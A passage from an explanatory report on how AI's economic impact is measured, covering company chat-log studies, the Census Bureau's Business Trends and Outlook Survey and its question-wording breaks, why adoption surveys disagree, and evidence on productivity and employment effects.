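Even a representative set of conversations would have to be matched to the right tasks. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot with the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey that asks workers which of their tasks they use AI for. The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4.

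Bick and colleagues attribute much of this to the way chats are matched to O*NET tasks. These tasks combine an activity with its purpose in a particular job, such as drafting legal documents, but a chat often shows only the activity. Over 15% of ChatGPT messages were matched to "Edit written materials or documents", a task found in the occupations of 2.4% of workers. The ten most common tasks made up 46% to 61% of use in the logs, compared with 22% in the survey.

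Some disagreement is expected because the survey counts people and the logs count chats, so a programmer who opens forty conversations a day counts only once in the survey. The Claude data in the comparison also date from early 2025, before the survey began asking about tasks. Workers may also forget uses or not realise that a feature in their software is AI. But the bunching of chats under a few generic tasks looks like a classification error, which affects any occupation score built on those classifications. Bick and colleagues suggest sorting chats by basic activity instead. The sources agree better at that coarser level, with writing the most common use in both the survey and the ChatGPT data.

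They also show why shares of conversations cannot give a productivity figure by themselves. As in the task formula, the economy-wide gain depends on how much of the economy's work people do with AI. If the average gain on that work is 30%, productivity rises by 6% when people do 20% of the economy's work with AI, and by 1.5% when they do 5% of it. The mix of conversations could be identical in both cases, because people who don't use AI leave no logs.

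### Other companies' records, and the case for keeping them

OpenAI and Microsoft have similarly studied the use of their own products. Unlike Anthropic's work, *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) links use to job titles, for ChatGPT Enterprise. Its worker sample covers 1,764 organisations and 17.4 million messages. Early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones. The amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold at firms that had already adopted it by June 2025.

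A count of firms using AI would miss that growth within existing customers. Job titles also spare researchers from guessing a user's occupation from the text of a chat, although Chatterji and colleagues lack usable titles for some users. Their data exclude personal accounts and other companies' products. More text also does not necessarily mean more output of any value.

The Copilot score that Yin and Ogut tested comes from Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025), by Tomlinson and colleagues, which rates occupations using about 200,000 conversations from September 2024. Copilot's user base matched the workforce more closely than the others Yin and Ogut examined, but its correlation with employment shares was only 0.33.

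All three companies measure products they sell. Anthropic chooses the categories and cut-offs and uses its own model to grade the model's success, whereas a national statistics office would not let a manufacturer grade the quality of its own goods. Outsiders can reanalyse the published totals but cannot check the labels against the conversations. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies, but they too had access only to aggregate data. There is no clear sign that Anthropic biases its results upwards, and it cut its own productivity estimate by a third or more.

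The logs offer detail and speed. The January edition recorded over 3,000 distinct tasks on Claude.ai, far more than any survey could ask one person about, and the sampling that began in 2026 can detect a change within hours, while GDP comes out quarterly. The logs also record what people did rather than what they remember doing. Yin and Ogut accept that the logs are informative about how intensively active users apply AI to each task, and Microsoft's *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) likewise argues for continued direct measurement of real workflows.

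Anthropic does not offer its index as a replacement for the national accounts. Its June edition says that Claude's impact will show up in aggregates such as employment and productivity "as much as its usage logs". The argument for studying the logs anyway is that AI will probably have its first effects where people already use it most.

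## Adoption surveys: the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey

Firms and workers that do not use AI leave no usage logs, so counting them requires a survey. The main official source in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), a fortnightly survey of firms that has asked about AI since September 2023.

### How the survey works

Every year the Census Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses and divides it into six groups of about 200,000. Every two weeks it sends the questionnaire to one group, so a firm receives it once every 12 weeks. The Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) explains that the sample covers employers of all sizes in most private industries. It excludes farms, government and businesses without employees.

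The survey is voluntary, and only about a tenth of firms respond. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, reports about 20,000 responses a round in late 2025. To compensate, the Bureau gives extra weight to respondents from the states, industries and size classes where fewer firms replied. The largest size class is 20 or more employees, so this adjustment treats a firm of 25 people and a firm of 25,000 alike. It also cannot correct the results if firms that use AI are more willing to answer than similar firms that don't.

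The adoption rate is the weighted share of responding firms that answer yes. In late 2025, another 10% to 11% answered that they did not know. The Bureau keeps these firms in the denominator. Dropping them would have raised the rate from 18% to about 20%.

### Two changes of wording

The AI question covers the previous two weeks. Until autumn 2025 it was "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" In November 2025 it became "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in any of its business functions?" The original wording was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A furniture maker whose office staff wrote job adverts with a chatbot could reasonably have answered no to the old question but should answer yes to the new one.

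The series therefore has a break, and a second since October 2026. The starting figure below comes from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The next two follow from the growth rates Allen reports, which use four-round averages. The rest are Census figures for single rounds, republished in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

| Period | What the question asked about | Firms using AI |
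|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| September 2024 | AI in producing goods or services | 5.7% |
| September 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | 9.6% |
| **Break** | | |
| November 3–16, 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| April 20–May 3, 2026 | AI in any business function | 19.5% |
| September 21–October 4, 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
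| **Break** | | |
| October 5–18, 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% |
| October 19–November 1, 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0% |

Most of the jump in November 2025 came from the change in wording. The rate had been rising by about a third of a point a month, so real growth probably accounts for only about one of the nearly eight points. It is difficult to separate the two effects more exactly because the two series do not overlap and the Bureau collected no data for three rounds during that autumn's federal shutdown.

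The new wording increased reported AI use by a much larger proportion in some industries than in others. Of the five large industries that Allen examined, professional services had the smallest proportional increase, at 47%, and manufacturing had the largest, at 159%. Those percentages imply a rise from about 23% to 33% of firms in professional services, and from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing. The difference makes sense because a consultancy sells text and analysis, so most of its AI use already counted as producing services under the old wording, whereas a manufacturer may use AI mainly in the office. In percentage points, however, the increase was larger in professional services (10.6 against 7.5).

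The second change followed an executive order of September 29, 2026, which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government usage. Since October 19 the Bureau has asked firms about "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that this was formerly called AI. Willison (2026) noted the change in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The question's examples also changed, from a list that included machine learning and voice recognition to one that includes generative tools for marketing, product design and coding. The unfamiliar name might lower the number of firms answering yes, while the more up-to-date examples might raise it. Reported use has barely moved so far, but two rounds are too few to rule out a small effect, or two effects that cancel out.

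BTOS estimates of AI use among large firms are noisy, even when averaged over several rounds, because firms with at least 250 employees make up about 2% of responses, or roughly 440 a round. In September 2025, a widely shared chart by the investment firm Apollo appeared to show AI use among these firms falling from around 14% to 12%. Willison found that, under the broader wording, their six-round average rose from about 30% in early 2026 to 40.7% in October.

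### Why surveys report 18%, 41% and 78%

Allen compared three surveys from the last two months of 2025 whose headline results are far apart.

| Survey | Who answers | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Firms | Firms that use AI, each counted once | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Employment at firms that use AI | 78% |

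The Real-Time Population Survey, the online survey that Bick and colleagues compared with chat logs, gets 5,000 to 6,000 responses a quarter to its AI questions. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's monthly survey of executives, included questions about AI in November 2025 and received 1,032 responses.

Adoption estimates differ partly because they count different things. For example, an economy of 200 workers might have nine firms of 10 people and one firm of 110. Only the large firm uses AI, and 40 of its staff work with it. The adoption rate could correctly be reported as 10% if every firm counts equally (one firm in ten), 55% if each firm is weighted by its number of employees (110 of 200), or 20% if the survey counts workers who use AI (40 of 200).

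About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, and together they employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI the most. Allen concludes that the survey results probably diverge mainly because the surveys count different things and sample different firms.

Later Census data suggest that weighting explains less than a quarter of the 60-point gap. When the Bureau's researchers weighted BTOS answers by employment for November 2025 to January 2026, the adoption rate rose 14 points, from 18% to 32%. Weighting also makes little difference in the executive survey, where 69% of firms use AI if each firm counts equally.

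The worker survey is also hard to reconcile with the BTOS. 41% of workers reported using generative AI for their jobs, and 35% had done so in the previous week, but firms that reported using AI in the BTOS had only 32% of employment. The BTOS share should be at least as large, because it counts everyone at a firm that uses AI, including those who do not use it themselves. The two surveys cover somewhat different people, since the BTOS excludes government, but it still seems likely that many firms either do not know what their staff do with AI or do not think it worth reporting.

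The form of the question probably matters a great deal. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and machine learning for data processing, and counted a firm as a user if it had any of them. The employment-weighted rate was 78% on that measure and 54% for large language models alone. A checklist can also remind people of uses they would otherwise forget. BTOS respondents answer a single yes-or-no question, and Allen suggests that some may still assume it concerns only substantial use, as the older wording did.

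Executives may know more about their firm's plans than whoever fills in a Census form, but they may also feel pressure to say that the firm uses AI. A few years ago they may have felt pressure not to say so, when companies worried about the security of chatbots and some employees used them without permission. If so, reported use has grown partly because people have become more willing to admit it.

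Payment records avoid these problems. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026, about twice the BTOS rate. But those data cover customers of Ramp, which provides corporate cards and spending software, so they have the same platform selection problem as chat logs.

### How firms use AI

The survey counts a firm as one adopter whether it uses AI once a fortnight to polish a newsletter or has rebuilt its customer service around it. To learn more, the Census Bureau asked the whole sample a set of supplementary questions between November 2025 and February 2026. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed about 117,000 responses in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

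The supplement asked about 15 business functions, and 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer. The most common function was sales and marketing (52%), followed by strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Workers mostly used generative AI for writing or editing, and few firms used it for production or distribution.

Of the firms using AI, 66% reported that it only augmented tasks. Among firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. These figures are based on firms' own summaries of their AI use, so they are not directly comparable with Anthropic's split between automation and augmentation, which describes individual conversations.

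Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment over the previous six months, and 2.3% reported that AI had increased it. The first AI supplement, two years earlier, had found 2.6% and 2.8%. Only about 5% of firms used AI at that time, so these percentages are presumably shares of the firms that use AI, not of all firms. Tabarrok reads them as good news for jobs. They are reassuring about layoffs, but the survey counts firms, not jobs, so a company that cuts 5,000 posts counts the same as one that cuts a single post. Managers might also not count a junior position they never advertised as a reduction in employment, although slower hiring of young workers is the main effect researchers have looked for in payroll data.

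Firms that use AI more broadly tend to report better commercial performance, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, but this does not show that AI improved their performance. A profitable firm has more money to spend on new software, and good managers may both run a business well and adopt new tools early. Firms that used AI in more functions, or had invested more in changing their operations for it, were also more likely to report employment decreases. After the researchers accounted for those two factors, use of AI in workers' tasks was not significantly linked to employment decreases. If this pattern lasts, how deeply a firm builds AI into its operations will predict employment decreases better than whether its workers use AI in their tasks.

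### Can firms predict their own use?

The BTOS also asks whether a firm expects to use AI in the next six months, which could make the survey an early indicator. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, BEA working paper, July 2026) compares these expectations with reported use six months later.

AI adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to their expectations. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, TechInformed reported. In the last quarter of 2025, over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. Firms in finance and professional services still underestimated how much their AI use would grow.

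BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that expectations were, on average, within two percentage points of later use. This is less impressive for the early forecasts, because when fewer than 4% of firms used AI, a two-point error was more than half of the rate being predicted. The recent forecasts are more impressive because adoption is now several times higher, but there have been few of them.

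Highfill and Samuels also examined whether early adopters of AI achieved their aims. They compared the reasons firms gave for using AI in 2016–2018 with later output and productivity in each industry. Productivity later grew relatively fast in industries where firms had more often wanted to expand their range of goods or services. There was no significant relative fall in labour's contribution to growth in industries where firms had more often wanted to automate labour. The industry data are too coarse to isolate AI's effect, and the systems these firms used predate ChatGPT by several years.

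### Whether adoption means impact

Adoption rates are a poor guide to AI's economic impact unless use changes what firms produce, and studies looking for that link have had mixed results. In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels compared the growth of industries within each state with how often their workers told Gallup they used AI. Industries with more frequent use had stronger output growth after 2020. The BTOS measure, which varied only by industry, showed no such pattern. But the output data end in 2024 and the measures of AI use begin in 2025, so the result may simply mean that growing industries adopt AI sooner. The researchers call their estimates descriptive.

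Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

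The same executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. There is little reason to trust either forecast very far. The reports of no effect so far are better evidence, but mainly against large effects, because sales and staffing vary for so many reasons that an executive could easily miss a productivity gain of 1%.

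In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), Bick, Blandin and Deming used the November 2024 Real-Time Population Survey to ask workers who had used generative AI in the past week how much longer the same work would have taken without it. Users reported saving an average of 5.4% of their hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Roughly 26% of workers had used it that week, so the saving across the whole workforce was about 1.4% of hours (0.26 × 5.4%). This measure is closer to the task formula than an adoption rate is, because it combines how many people use AI with how much time it saves them. It still depends on users' guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI, and AI has become much more capable since 2024.

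Time saved with AI also may not increase output. Suppose AI helps an architect finish a planning report two hours early. If she takes a longer lunch, the firm produces no more, and its records show the same hours because she is salaried, so measured productivity does not change. If she starts the next drawing, output may not rise until the planning office, which works at its old pace, approves the previous one. She may also spend the two hours checking the report for mistakes that AI introduced.

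Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, adds that experiments usually give people a well-defined task and often some training, whereas workers in ordinary jobs have to find good uses for AI themselves. In a Boston Consulting Group survey he cites, only 36% of workers felt properly trained to use AI.

Administrative records can be used to measure AI's effects without relying on people's impressions. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They chose 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to be useful, then compared changes in pay and hours between users and non-users, and between workplaces that did and did not encourage use. Users reported average time savings of about 3%, but the researchers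 found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations. The first version of the paper ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

This is stronger evidence about pay and hours than about output. A firm can become more productive without any change in its pay records if the employer keeps the gains, or if workers produce more in the same hours for the same wage. The results also end in 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot and few firms had agents that could carry out long tasks on their own.
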